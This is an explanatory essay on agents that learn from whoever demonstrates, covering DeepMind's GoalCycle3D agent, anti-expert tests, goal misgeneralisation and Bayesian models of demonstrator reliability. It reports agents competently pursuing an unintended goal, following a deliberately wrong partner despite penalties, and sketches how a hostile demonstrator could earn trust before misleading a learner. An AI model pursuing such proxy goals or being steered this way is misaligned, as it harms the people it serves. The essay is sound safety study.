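# Malicious, careless and unrepresentative demonstrators as a hazard for agents that learn from whoever is present

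## What is an in-context social learner, and how is one trained?

An in-context social learner is an artificial agent that picks up behaviour from the people or agents around it while it is in use. It keeps what it learns from them in its short-term memory. The weights of its neural network, which are the numbers that determine how the network responds to input, change during training and stay fixed afterwards. The person or agent it observes is called the demonstrator, whether or not they intend to teach anything.

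DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described one such agent in 2022, and in 2026 several robotics groups showed machines that attempt an unfamiliar manual task after a single short demonstration. This ability saves a great deal of training, but it also makes the agent's behaviour depend on who is present. That person may be hostile or careless, or may have different goals and habits from the people the agent should serve. How serious this hazard is depends on which behaviour the agent learns in training and which it takes from the demonstrator.

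### Two ways of learning from people

The more familiar method is imitation learning, in which developers record experts doing a task and train a network to copy them. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), for example, describes a person steering an agent past obstacles with a keyboard. At every step the developers store the environment's state and the person's action, and the network learns to choose the same action in the same state. The demonstrations shape the network's weights during this training. A different task needs new recordings and more training. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) point out in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that somebody also has to pick the tasks, find people who are good at them and collect the data.

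In-context social learning moves the demonstration from training to use. Training instils only a general skill, that of getting useful behaviour out of watching someone, and the content comes later from whomever the agent meets. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, offer a convenient notation for the difference. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, θ, and on an internal state, φ, which changes from moment to moment as observations come in. Imitation learning alters θ. An in-context learner adapts with θ frozen, through changes in φ alone. Reset φ and the agent loses what the demonstrator showed it, while the skill of learning from demonstrators remains. (Roboticists tend to call the approach "in-context imitation learning", as *ICLR* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, does. Despite the name, it involves no further training.)

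The DeepMind agent acquired its skill through reinforcement learning. The agent acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. Its experience is divided into episodes, separate runs of a task that each last 1,800 time steps. At the start of each episode, the agent reappears in a random place with its internal state reset.

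The agent's memory within an episode comes from a recurrent network. At each step, the network combines the new observation with a running summary of the past, then carries the updated summary to the next step.

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, can result when the task changes from one episode to the next. No fixed routine earns much reward across all the tasks, so training favours weights that let the network work out the current task during the episode and act accordingly. Watching a competent partner, if one is present, may be the quickest way to work out the task. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, describe their setting as learning to learn from other agents.

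### A task with a hidden answer

The DeepMind team built a simulated world for this purpose, GoalCycle3D, which extends a simpler grid game by Ndousse and colleagues. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), the version published in Nature Communications, describes the rules. The agent moves a body over bumpy ground and past obstacles, among several coloured spheres called goals. It earns reward by entering the spheres in a cyclic order. The simulator randomly chooses this order and the spheres' positions at the start of every episode, and does not reveal the order to the agent.

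Suppose the rewarded cycle runs red, green, blue, yellow and back to red. An agent that starts at red gets +1, because the first sphere always gives +1. Moving next to green or yellow gives another +1, since either direction around the cycle is correct. Moving from red to blue instead gives −1, and the agent must then continue as if blue had been its first sphere. Re-entering the sphere it has just left gives 0. The best strategy is to find a correct order early and repeat it until the episode ends.

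With n goals there are (n − 1)! possible cycles, and two of them earn reward, the one the simulator drew and its reverse. An agent that picks a cycle at random is right with probability 2/(n − 1)!, which is one in three for four goals, one in twelve for five and one in sixty for six. The team never used fewer than four goals, so a random guess is right at most a third of the time.

The agent perceives the world through a simulated laser scanner that reports what kind of object each ray hits, how far away it is and, for goals, the colour. It sees other players only as moving bodies and has to translate what it sees into movements of its own. According to the supplementary information to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission*, its network also receives the reward from the previous step, so a penalty for a wrong sphere reaches the network.

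During training the agent shares the world with an expert, a scripted bot that has access to the correct order. In GoalCycle3D the bot is worth watching because its path is evidence about the order, which the agent cannot see, and watching it carries no penalty. The supplement contains a short argument that if the agent observed the world completely and learned a separate value for every state, the expert's movements would add no information about reward, and reinforcement learning could not produce copying.

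### Scoring what passes from one player to another

A high score in GoalCycle3D does not prove that the agent learned from anyone, since it might have worked out the order alone. The team therefore defined a measure of cultural transmission, its term for the passing of knowledge from one individual to another. Let E be the expert's score over an episode. Let A_full be the agent's score when the expert stays throughout, A_half its score when the expert leaves halfway, and A_solo its score when the expert never appears. Then

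CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

An agent that ignores the expert scores about the same in all three conditions, so its CT is near 0. An agent that can only follow the expert matches its score when the expert stays throughout (A_full ≈ E), earns about half as much if the expert leaves halfway (A_half ≈ E/2) and earns nothing alone, so its CT is about ½ + ¼, or 0.75. For a CT near 1, the agent must also keep scoring at the expert's rate after the expert leaves, so that A_half is close to E.

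*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* acknowledges that the score separates following from remembering rather poorly. An agent that earns nothing alone and has a CT of 0.85 may follow the expert perfectly and then manage 40 per cent of the expert's rate from memory, or it may manage 85 per cent in both halves of the episode.

### The training recipe

The team named its recipe MEDAL-ADR after the initials of its ingredients: memory, an expert, dropout, attention loss and automatic domain randomisation. The researchers removed ingredients and retrained the agent to find out which ones mattered.

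Without an expert, the agent never discovered that the spheres had an order. It lost points for wrong guesses and explored too haphazardly to find the rule, so it learned to avoid the spheres. It also scored zero when the team replaced its recurrent memory with a non-recurrent network of equal size, because it could not connect what it saw with anything it had seen before.

Even with an expert present and a memory, the agent ignored the bot until the researchers added an extra training target called an attention loss. The network has to predict the other player's relative position from its internal state, and training penalises the error, so the network cannot ignore that player. The researchers need the true position only to compute the penalty, so the finished agent works from its scanner alone.

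Expert dropout means that the bot disappears and reappears at random within an episode, with a small probability of switching between visible and hidden at each time step. This gives the agent a reason to remember the route, which it would not need to do if it could always follow the bot. Agents trained without dropout learned to follow the bot but could not go on once it had left.

Automatic domain randomisation adapts task difficulty to the agent. The simulator samples seven settings, including world size, obstacle density, the bot's speed and how often it disappears, each from its own range. The training system regularly measures CT at the edges of these ranges, widening a range where CT exceeds 0.85 and narrowing it where CT falls below 0.75. An agent trained on the hardest worlds from the start learned almost nothing, and one trained on a fixed mixture of easy and hard worlds did well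 on only some tasks. With the adaptive schedule, social learning emerged after roughly 100 hours in small, simple worlds, and the whole run took more than 300 hours.

The adaptive schedule produces the most capable social learner, but it also keeps the agent dependent on demonstrations. In a small empty world with four goals and no automatic adjustment, training went through four stages. The agent first explored with little success, then learned to follow the bot, and CT rose to 0.75. Next it learned to remember the route, and CT approached 1. Finally it began to test different goal orders for itself, and CT fell back towards 0 while its score kept rising. It eventually outscored the bot, which was scripted to pass through the centre of every sphere even though touching the sphere was enough. Under the adaptive schedule, in which the world grew as the agent improved, CT stayed above 0.7 and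 the agent never reached the independent stage.

### Does the behaviour really come from the demonstrator?

The researchers tested the finished agent on tasks held back from training, replaying a human's recorded path in place of the bot. A member of the team who knew the correct order had played each task alone. CT reached 0.85 on four-goal tasks in empty worlds, although the best agents had never trained on four-goal games or on any human movement, and was lower with five goals. All the recordings came from one person, who played almost perfectly, so the result shows that the skill carries over from a bot's way of moving to a human's but provides very little evidence about people in general.

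In a separate memory test, the expert accompanied the agent for 900 steps and then left for good. The agent kept scoring well for several more stretches of 900 steps, longer than any training episode.

To show that information had passed from the demonstrator to the agent, Bhoopchand and colleagues borrowed the two-option test from animal research, where psychologists used it on budgerigars in the 1960s. The experimenter picks a problem with two equally good solutions and shows each solution to half of the animals. If the animals favour the solution they saw, they probably imitated it. GoalCycle3D suits this test because every cycle gives the same reward in both directions. The expert went round one way in some episodes and the opposite way in others, over 1,000 trials, and every correct cycle the agent completed ran in the demonstrated direction.

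Reward cannot explain that preference, because the other direction would have given just as much. When two options give the same reward, the agent follows the demonstrator's choice. The test doesn't show whether the agent remembers a path through space or the order of the spheres. To find out, the team suggests moving the spheres at the moment the expert leaves.

### Why designers want this ability

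The most practical reason to learn from others is to avoid the mistakes that come with learning by trial and error, which can be expensive or dangerous in driving or household work. Ndousse and colleagues observe that such settings are full of people who already know what to do. Watching one of them for a few minutes could replace a long and clumsy search.

Designers also don't need a human dataset. The DeepMind agent trained entirely with scripted bots, but it picks up new behaviour from a single human demonstration, according to *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022), an overview of DeepMind's work. Bhoopchand and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot that adjusts when someone moves the spoons or a new chef arrives with different skills. The robot can keep what it sees in local memory, without sending recordings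 of the household to a central server.

Current robots save data in a more limited sense. They can attempt a new task after a single demonstration, but they still often fail. GEN-1.5, a model from the company Generalist AI, succeeded 59 per cent of the time on ten simple tasks after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, according to Xataka's *Hasta ahora había que entrenar a un robot para cada tarea nueva*. It had first trained on more than half a million hours of physical interaction, so it saves data only on each additional task. HOST, a Chinese system that watches one human video, averaged 62 per cent over 50 tasks absent from its training, according to Piacente (2026) in *Robots aprenden nuevas habilidades viendo un solo vídeo de 30 segundos*. S1, a model from the American company Skild AI, reached 66 per cent on new tasks, according to TecnoAndroid's *Skild AI, il robot impara un compito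 guardando un solo video*. Conventional training needed about 380 demonstrations to do as well, though it reached 86 per cent with 2,000.

A demonstration can also convey what an instruction leaves out. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, gives the example of a request to put away the groceries, which does not mention where the milk goes or that the owner likes the jars pushed to one side of the fridge. Someone who puts the groceries away once in front of the robot has specified both.

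Reinforcement learning finds whatever earns reward, and the result need not resemble the way people do things. But an agent that learns mostly from its own experience can still take up the habits of those it copies. The DeepMind agent, for example, goes round the spheres the way its partner did when either way would earn reward. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) argue more broadly for letting agents acquire human norms through experience in a human environment. They warn that a manipulated environment can teach bad conduct as effectively as a good one teaches good conduct. The agent in their model learns from rewards that people give rather than by copying within an episode, but the warning applies to both.

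All of these benefits depend on the agent watching someone worth copying. The DeepMind agent always did during training. Its partners knew the correct order and followed it almost without fault, and reinforcement learning strengthened copying because it earned reward. Bhoopchand and colleagues point this out, and report that the agent will also follow an incorrect demonstration.

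## What does such an agent do when its demonstrator is wrong?

DeepMind researchers tested the agent with several kinds of faulty demonstrator, including a bot that headed for the spheres in the right order but moved erratically, and one that always headed for a wrong sphere. The agent kept following the demonstrator even when it lost a point at nearly every sphere it entered.

### Erratic movement

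The mildest test, from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, added increasing amounts of random noise to the bot's actions but left its knowledge of the order intact. The bot stayed for 900 steps, then left the agent alone for another 900. The researchers divided the agent's score over the whole episode by what a noise-free bot earns in 900 steps, so a perfect follower with no memory would score 1 and one with a perfect memory would score 2.

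With up to about 30 per cent noise, the agent could work out the route and repeat it after the bot had left. With up to about 50 per cent, it could still follow the bot while the bot was there. Beyond that, the bot moved too erratically to show a usable route. The agent had never trained with a noisy bot, so its tolerance of noise went beyond what it had learned.

However, the test doesn't show that the agent can tell a good demonstration from a bad one. A noisy bot's path wobbles differently on each lap, but the bot still heads for the correct spheres in the correct order, so the agent benefits from following it as long as the route is visible. This reasoning doesn't apply to a bot that makes the same mistake on every lap.

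### A wrong order

The team next had the bot visit the spheres in the wrong order for the first half of an episode and then disappear. The agent followed it into the wrong spheres and kept repeating the wrong route once alone, because it had learned to remember routes through expert dropout.

In another episode, the bot showed a correct order for 900 steps and then switched to an incorrect one. The agent kept following the bot. It could have ignored the bot and stayed on the correct route, since it had spent half the episode collecting reward along it and the memory tests show that it can repeat such a route without help.

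Both results come from plots of single episodes, so they show that the agent can behave this way, but not how often it does. Nobody can reanalyse the episodes plotted in the journal article, because Bhoopchand and colleagues did not log the underlying data.

### The anti-expert

Later in 2022, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reported a larger test in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They paired the finished agent with three scripted partners: the usual expert, a bot that behaved at random, and an "anti-expert" that always went to an incorrect next sphere. Each pairing ran with 100 random seeds, in worlds with obstacles and five goals, and the partner never left. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) write in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that they "didn't design" the failure, which came out of the earlier work on cultural transmission.

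The agent continued to follow its partner, and with the anti-expert it scored far below a random policy. A random agent seldom reaches a sphere, so it usually scores 0 or 1, while an agent that follows the anti-expert reaches one sphere after another, nearly all of them wrong. Videos of randomly picked episodes on *Goal Misgeneralization*, the web page that accompanies the paper, show the same pattern.

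The agent loses so much because it is competent. Shah and colleagues also turned the agent's observations upside down, and it got stuck near one edge of the map, did nothing coherent and lost very little. With the anti-expert, it could still avoid obstacles and keep up with its partner, so it followed its partner into penalties.

### The penalties that the agent could see

The agent's network received each penalty, so the agent had evidence that something was wrong. Shah and colleagues would have liked it to follow the anti-expert to the first two spheres, register the penalty at the second, then stop following and explore until it found the right order. Instead, it kept following the anti-expert as the penalties accumulated.

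One unit in the agent's memory offers a clue to the reason. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that this unit's activity jumps whenever the agent enters a sphere. A penalty makes the jump smaller when the agent is alone, but not when the expert is present. The researchers suggest that the unit responds to expected reward. If so, penalties do reach the network and lower the reward it expects, but the expert's presence cancels that effect. This interpretation rests on one unit in a handful of episodes, and the researchers did not alter the unit's activity to see whether the agent's behaviour would change.

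Some language models are similarly insensitive to reward. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) had a model attempt a task repeatedly, adding each attempt and the reward it earned to the model's prompt. It then left the attempts unchanged but reversed the rewards, so that the best attempts had the lowest rewards, replaced them with random values, or removed them. The model still did better than it did without past attempts in its prompt, and the content of the rewards made little difference to the improvement. The parallel is loose, because these models were reading their own earlier attempts rather than a demonstrator's, but it suggests that a network that can see a reward will not necessarily use it.

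### Why did correct rewards teach the wrong goal?

The agent's reward depended only on the order in which it visited the spheres, as its designers intended, and not on following the demonstrator. Shah and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in new conditions competently pursues an unintended goal that had earned full reward in training. It differs from specification gaming, in which a system exploits a badly chosen reward.

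Their explanation compares two possible outcomes of training. Let θ₁ be a set of weights that makes the agent seek out the right spheres, using its partner as evidence for as long as the evidence is good. Let θ₂ be a set that makes it follow its partner, or the remembered route if the partner is absent. Write s(θ, D) for the score that an agent with weights θ earns across a set of situations D. In training the partner always knew the correct order, so

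s(θ₁, D_train) ≈ s(θ₂, D_train)

Once D includes an anti-expert, the second score falls far below the first. The training scores did not favour θ₁, so which of the two emerges depends on chance, such as the random starting weights, and on which behaviour the network learns more easily. Following was probably easier to learn here, because the attention loss already forced the network to track its partner's position, whereas testing an order for itself would require it to remember which moves brought a penalty.

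The same paper describes a simpler case from the video game CoinRun. An agent earns its reward by reaching a coin, which in the standard training levels always lies at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the trained agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. Making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score. Getting the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward in training, and the agent learned to run to the right. The DeepMind agent similarly learned to follow its partner instead of pursuing the intended goal.

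The team also designed the training to keep the agent from reaching the independent stage, because it wanted to study strong imitation. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* explains that, for this purpose, learning from the expert always had to work better than acting independently. Cook and colleagues later saw a related effect in a game of guessing a hidden sequence of digits. Agents that had trained beside very accurate partners then made less progress than agents whose partners had sometimes made mistakes, which the researchers attributed to over-reliance on others.

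Including a few bad demonstrators in training might not have prevented the failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average score can still produce an unintended goal if the optimisation is only approximate, as it is in practice. Rare situations contribute little to the average, so an agent can handle them badly and still come close to the best score. The paper also considers training that minimises the agent's worst expected regret, its largest expected shortfall from the best achievable score in any environment. In theory, this rules out the problem. In the paper's grid-world experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary randomised training but did not always find the ideal policy.

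The anti-expert result may not fully fit the definition of goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new conditions, or that a little further tuning would make it so. The DeepMind agent cannot solve the task when no bot is present, so even if it had stopped following the anti-expert, it might not have known how to search for the right order. But agents that trained in the small empty world did eventually start to experiment, so it may have been close to having the ability. The episode in which the expert started going wrong halfway through is a clearer case, because the agent had already seen the correct route and could certainly repeat a route from memory.

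### What a wrong partner gives away

The anti-expert tests used five goals, and with five goals a partner that is always wrong reveals the right answer. This is calculated from the task's rules and is not an experimental result.

Suppose the rewarded cycle through the five spheres is A, B, C, D, E and back to A. Drawn in that order around a circle, the spheres form a pentagon. Each sphere has two neighbours on the pentagon, and an anti-expert always moves to one of the two spheres that are not neighbours. The lines joining non-neighbours form a five-pointed star, which runs A, C, E, B, D and back to A.

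An agent that goes round the pentagon earns +1 at every sphere, or +20 after 20 entries. An agent that follows the star earns +1 for the first sphere, which always counts as correct, and −1 for each of the other 19, for a total of −18. An agent that picked the next sphere at random from the other four would score much better than the star-follower. It would be right about two times in five and average about −2.6 over the same 20 entries.

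Five spheres have ten possible links between them, five in the pentagon and the other five in the star. A learner that watches a full lap of the star and knows that every step is wrong can rule out those five links. The remaining five form a single cycle, the pentagon, so the anti-expert conveys as much about the order as the expert does.

The learner also has to work out which kind of partner it has. Suppose it allows for two possibilities, a partner that is always right and one that is always wrong. It can't distinguish them at the first sphere, which earns +1 in either case, but it can at the second, which earns +1 after a correct step and −1 after a wrong one. If it gets −1, it could stop, watch the rest of the lap and take the pentagon for its remaining 18 entries. It would finish on +18, ignoring the time spent watching. An agent that never considered a hostile partner would finish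 on −18 with the same bot.

Having five goals makes the deduction unusually easy. With six, there are 60 possible cycles, counting both directions as one, and a lap made up entirely of wrong steps still leaves three. The deduction also needs a partner that is reliably wrong. A partner that mixes right and wrong steps leaves more doubt, and one that moves at random gives no information about the order.

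### How far do these results reach?

There is less evidence about human demonstrators than about bots. The one human demonstrator, a member of the study team, made almost no mistakes, and all the wrong demonstrations came from scripted bots. People hesitate, double back and correct themselves, and none of these tests shows how the agent would respond to that.

The demonstrators also did not respond to the learner. The human was a replayed recording that the agent could not bump into, and the anti-expert followed a fixed policy. A hostile person could watch the agent and adapt, for instance by behaving well until a mistake would do serious harm. The expert that turned wrong halfway is a crude version of this tactic, and it misled the agent. A well-meaning person might notice the agent going astray and correct it, which the tests also leave out.

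An agent navigating among spheres loses only one point for choosing a wrong sphere and can recover at the next one. Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a world in which nothing is irreversible and the rewarding order never changes during an episode. If steps could not be undone, copying a single error could do far more harm. If the order could change, an expert might have switched routes for that reason, and following it at first would be sensible. The agent would still be able to tell from the penalties if it had guessed wrong.

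All these tests also used agents trained by the same method. Shah and colleagues stress that their account cannot be used to predict whether training will produce the intended goal or the unintended one, and they call for research on how often each occurs.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the anti-expert test, with bots or with people. In the closest later experiment, *Any2Act* (2026) gave a real robot an instruction together with a demonstration that either matched it or contradicted it, for example by showing a different object or order of steps. With a matching demonstration, the robot kept to the instructed order in 96.3 per cent of trials and completed the task in 67.3 per cent. With a contradictory one, it did what the demonstration showed.

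A separate check on recorded data compared the arm movements the system predicted with those actually made. Swapping one demonstration for another of the same task barely changed the prediction error, but swapping in a demonstration of a different task raised it by 59 per cent. This experiment is not a replication, because the wrong demonstrations were competent performances of a different task from the one instructed, and the robot had no penalties to learn from. *Any2Act* presents the sensitivity as a merit, on the grounds that a robot that learns from demonstrations should change its behaviour when the demonstration changes.

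## How do malicious, careless and unrepresentative demonstrators differ, and how far should each be believed?

The anti-expert was a scripted bot that went wrong at every step. People who show a learner the wrong thing are less consistent, and their reasons differ. A careless person makes mistakes, a malicious one wants to mislead, and an unrepresentative one performs well but serves somebody else's goals or tastes. How much of a demonstration is worth keeping depends on which kind of person gave it.

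### Competence, intent and typicality

A kitchen robot that learns by watching whoever is cooking could meet all three kinds of demonstrator. A tired host who puts the good carving knife in the dishwasher is careless, because the host knows better and would be sorry to see the robot copy it. A flatmate with a grudge who repeatedly shows the robot that the freezer door stays open is malicious. The flatmate may also be very competent, since misleading someone reliably requires knowing the right answer. A visiting restaurant chef salts every dish to restaurant taste, though somebody in the house has high blood pressure. The chef is skilled and sincere but unrepresentative of the people the robot works for.

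Demonstrators differ in competence (the ability to do the task as intended), intent (whether they want the learner to get it right) and typicality (how closely their goals and habits match those of the people the agent should serve). Models of how people judge sources usually cover the first two. *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies*, for example, divides credibility into expertise, the ability to give accurate information, and trustworthiness, the intention to give it. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), on language models under pressure from users, makes the same division and adds a check on whether the message fits what the listener already knows. Typicality gets less attention, although *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, which concerns political sources, includes the direction and strength of a source's bias alongside expertise.

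Typicality is also the hardest of the three to judge by watching. Somebody with coeliac disease, who cannot eat gluten, may keep a separate toaster and rewash chopping boards that look clean. Most people do neither, so a robot that ignored unusual behaviour would ignore this too, and could make the person ill. In the person's own kitchen the habit is representative, because the comparison is with the people the robot serves, not the population at large. In a shared house it is right for one person's food and unnecessary for everyone else's. The robot can't work this out from the movements alone, so it has to know whose meal it is preparing, or ask.

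### What more demonstrators can and cannot repair

Independent mistakes tend to cancel out. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated experts who each knew only some of the facts about a fictional world. When an expert didn't know a fact, the simulation filled in a random wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong country. The researchers then trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each got 20 per cent of the facts right, the model got more than 80 per cent right, provided it always gave its most probable answer. The experts' errors were spread across many different wrong answers, so the truth was usually the most common answer. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had found a similar effect in chess, where a model trained on people's games sometimes played better than any of them.

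The effect depends on wrong answers being spread across different actions. With only two possible actions, people who were right a fifth of the time would produce a large majority for the wrong one. Abreu and colleagues also point out that non-experts often have the same misconceptions.

A learner can improve on a plain vote by estimating how skilled each demonstrator is in each situation. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that does this while learning the task, without anyone labelling the good demonstrations. The method beat its competitors in 21 of 23 settings, by 7 per cent on average.

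Adding more demonstrators does not correct an unrepresentative sample, because the errors are all in the same direction. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India in 2021 with the official record. One typically had about 25,000 respondents who were not selected at random, and the other had about 2,700 and a designed sample. Both overstated how many adults had received a first dose, the large survey by 37 per cent on average and the small one by 14 per cent. More respondents of the same kind would have narrowed the large survey's margin of error without reducing its bias. Likewise, a robot that watched a hundred restaurant chefs would become confident about how much salt to use, but that amount may be wrong for a home kitchen.

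A hostile demonstrator can also study the learner's rule and exploit it. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analysed systems that train on the stated preferences of several people, any of whom may misreport to get their own way. They prove that with one existing method, a single strategic person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, this person disagrees with everybody else and exaggerates a preference about a feature nobody cares about, which gives them extra influence over the features people do care about.

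They also prove that a rule under which nobody can gain by misreporting achieves at most 1/k of the best policy's total benefit in the worst case. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which such a rule must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. Their method takes the median of people's estimated preferences and plans cautiously around the remaining uncertainty. Under extra assumptions, people gain little by lying, and the method approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and data points grow.

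These results concern preferences collected for training, but a learner that copies people as it watches them faces the same problem. An attacker can get past a filter for extreme behaviour by staying just inside its limit, and can gain the trust given to people with a good record by behaving well at first.

### Judging the demonstrator and the task together

A learner that meets a stranger doesn't know the right action or how reliable the stranger is, and evidence about either can change its estimate of the other. Bayesian source models assign probabilities to both and update them together. The learner's running estimate of how competent and well-meaning a demonstrator is can also be called a source model.

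Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, built such a model to explain how preschool children choose whom to believe about the names of objects. Write s for the correct name, x for the name that the informant gives, k for whether the informant is knowledgeable and i for whether they intend to help or hinder. Bayes' rule then gives

P(s, k, i | x) ∝ P(x | s, k, i) × P(s) × P(k) × P(i)

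The informant first forms a belief about the name. A knowledgeable informant always believes the correct name, while an ignorant informant believes a name picked at random. A helpful informant then favours saying the name most likely to make the learner share that belief, and an unhelpful informant favours names that will prevent this. If there are four possible names and the informant believes the first is correct, a helpful informant will probably give it, and an unhelpful informant will probably give one of the other three.

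A learner that already knows an object's name can use an informant's answer to judge the informant, and one that already knows how reliable the informant is can use the answer to infer the name. A knowledgeable liar is also informative, as the anti-expert was. Four-year-olds who hear that a puppet always lies about which of two cups hides a sweet usually pick the cup it didn't indicate.

In the philosophy of science, Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, use a simpler division. With probability r a source is fully reliable and always reports the truth. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability a whatever the facts are. In the simplest case, where the source reports directly on the hypothesis, n positive reports from it multiply the odds in favour of the hypothesis by

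1 + r / ((1 − r) aⁿ)

When r and a are both one half, this value is 3 after one report, 5 after two and 1,025 after ten. It grows without limit because a randomiser is very unlikely to keep giving the same report.

Neither reliable sources nor randomisers lie. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, describe an alternative model by Olsson and Angere in which reliability ranges from perfect accuracy, through chance, to "anti-reliability", where the truth is the opposite of what the source says. Their example is a used-car dealer who recommends one car over another.

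A system that can judge sources may not always do so. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that language models reliably detected made-up statistics when examining them in isolation, but treated them as valid when combining several sources.

### How much can one person prove?

The following example uses invented numbers and allows for people who are reliable, hostile or acting at random.

A learner must choose between two actions, A and B, and exactly one is right. It watches one person show A n times. With probability t = 0.9 the person is reliable and errs one time in ten, so e = 0.1. With probability c = 0.09 the person acts at random. With probability h = 0.01 the person is hostile and shows the wrong action nine times in ten. The likelihood ratio is the factor by which these demonstrations should multiply the odds that A is right:

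L(n) = [t(1 − e)ⁿ + c/2ⁿ + h eⁿ] / [t eⁿ + c/2ⁿ + h(1 − e)ⁿ]

The top line is the probability of seeing A n times if A is right, and the bottom line is the probability of seeing A n times if A is wrong. A trusting learner, which assumes everyone is reliable, multiplies the odds that A is right by 0.9/0.1 = 9 each time it sees A demonstrated. The table compares this learner with the cautious learner, which uses the formula.

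| Demonstrations of A | Trusting learner | Cautious learner, all from one person | Cautious learner, each from a different person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 81 | 19 | 35 |
| 3 | 729 | 34 | 210 |
| 4 | 6,561 | 49 | 1,249 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 88 | 55 million |

Suppose the learner has good reason to think A is wrong and starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against it, as it might with the flatmate's open freezer. After four demonstrations, the trusting learner favours A by more than six to one. The cautious learner's likelihood ratio approaches t/h = 90 but never passes it, so the odds stay at least 11 to 1 against A however many times one person repeats the demonstration.

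The limit comes entirely from the hostile one per cent. A reliable person is as likely to keep showing A when A is right as a hostile person is when A is wrong, so the agent cannot use repetition to tell them apart, though it can use it to rule out someone acting at random. If that one per cent acted at random instead, ten demonstrations would multiply the odds that A is right by about 3,200, and further demonstrations would keep raising that figure, as they do in Bovens and Hartmann's model.

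This also limits what the learner can find out about the person. If it has no prior view about A and B, the odds that the person is reliable rather than hostile stay at 90 to 1 however often it sees A. If it starts at 1,000 to 1 against A, ten demonstrations raise the probability that the person is hostile from 1 per cent to about 90 per cent. That is useful when the person is a saboteur, but the learner becomes just as suspicious of an honest person with surprising and correct knowledge. *Knowledge through social networks* describes the simpler alternative of assuming a fixed, moderate reliability for every unknown source instead of judging sources by how plausible they sound. A learner that does this will not become suspicious of either the honest expert or the saboteur.

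Knowing the right answer from another source helps the learner much more. If it knows that one demonstration was wrong, the most probable explanation, at 62 per cent, is still that a reliable person slipped. After four wrong demonstrations in a row, malice becomes the most probable explanation, just ahead of random behaviour. Carelessness and malice look alike at first, but the learner can identify malice by the regularity of the errors.

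An attacker who understands this will avoid regular errors. Suppose the flatmate first shows the robot three things it can check, all correctly. The odds of reliable against hostile rise from 90 to 1 to more than 65,000 to 1, because the learner expects hostile people to be wrong nine times in ten. Five demonstrations of the open freezer are now enough to overturn the 1,000 to 1 odds. Shafto and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their model, which covers an informant who always lies. They leave to later work the informant who sometimes tells the truth in order to deceive. A learner that expected this tactic would give people little credit for getting small things right.

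The example has so far left out unrepresentative people, who may matter more than hostile ones because there are more of them. Suppose that one visitor in ten has habits opposite to the household's on some question, so that t falls to 0.8. These visitors show the wrong action as steadily as a saboteur would, so the limit becomes 0.8/(0.01 + 0.1), or about 7. One person's demonstrations now count for very little, even if that person has done nothing suspicious. On questions where everyone's habits agree, such as whether to close the freezer, the limit goes back to about 90.

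### Count people, not repetitions

With the original numbers, two independent people can overturn the 1,000 to 1 odds, which one person cannot do. If each of them shows A three times, their likelihood ratios multiply to about 1,180. Four people who show it once each give a slightly higher ratio of 1,249, while four demonstrations from one person give only 49. A learner should therefore keep track of who showed it what, because a bare tally of demonstrations leaves out most of the information it needs.

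*The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001) shows that two matching reports from one source can sometimes be stronger evidence than matching reports from two sources. In its model, r is the probability that a source is reliable, and a is the probability that an unreliable source, which reports at random, gives a positive report. A second positive report is worth more from the same source when (1 − r)(1 − a) exceeds one half, which requires that most sources be randomisers and that randomisers seldom give positive reports. A task with ten possible actions and mostly incompetent demonstrators might have r = 0.2 and a = 0.1. In the simplest version of the model, two matching reports then multiply the odds by 26 if they come from one source and by about 12 if they come from two, because repeating the same unlikely action is evidence that the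 person is not acting at random. This is of little use against malice, since a saboteur can repeat an unlikely action as easily as an expert can.

Counting people also works only if they are separate people. The model by Shafto and colleagues favours the majority's answer because ignorant or unhelpful informants would rarely agree by chance, which they say holds "as long as there is no collusion". A single attacker who controls several robots, accounts or video feeds can supply as many apparent witnesses as the learner requires.

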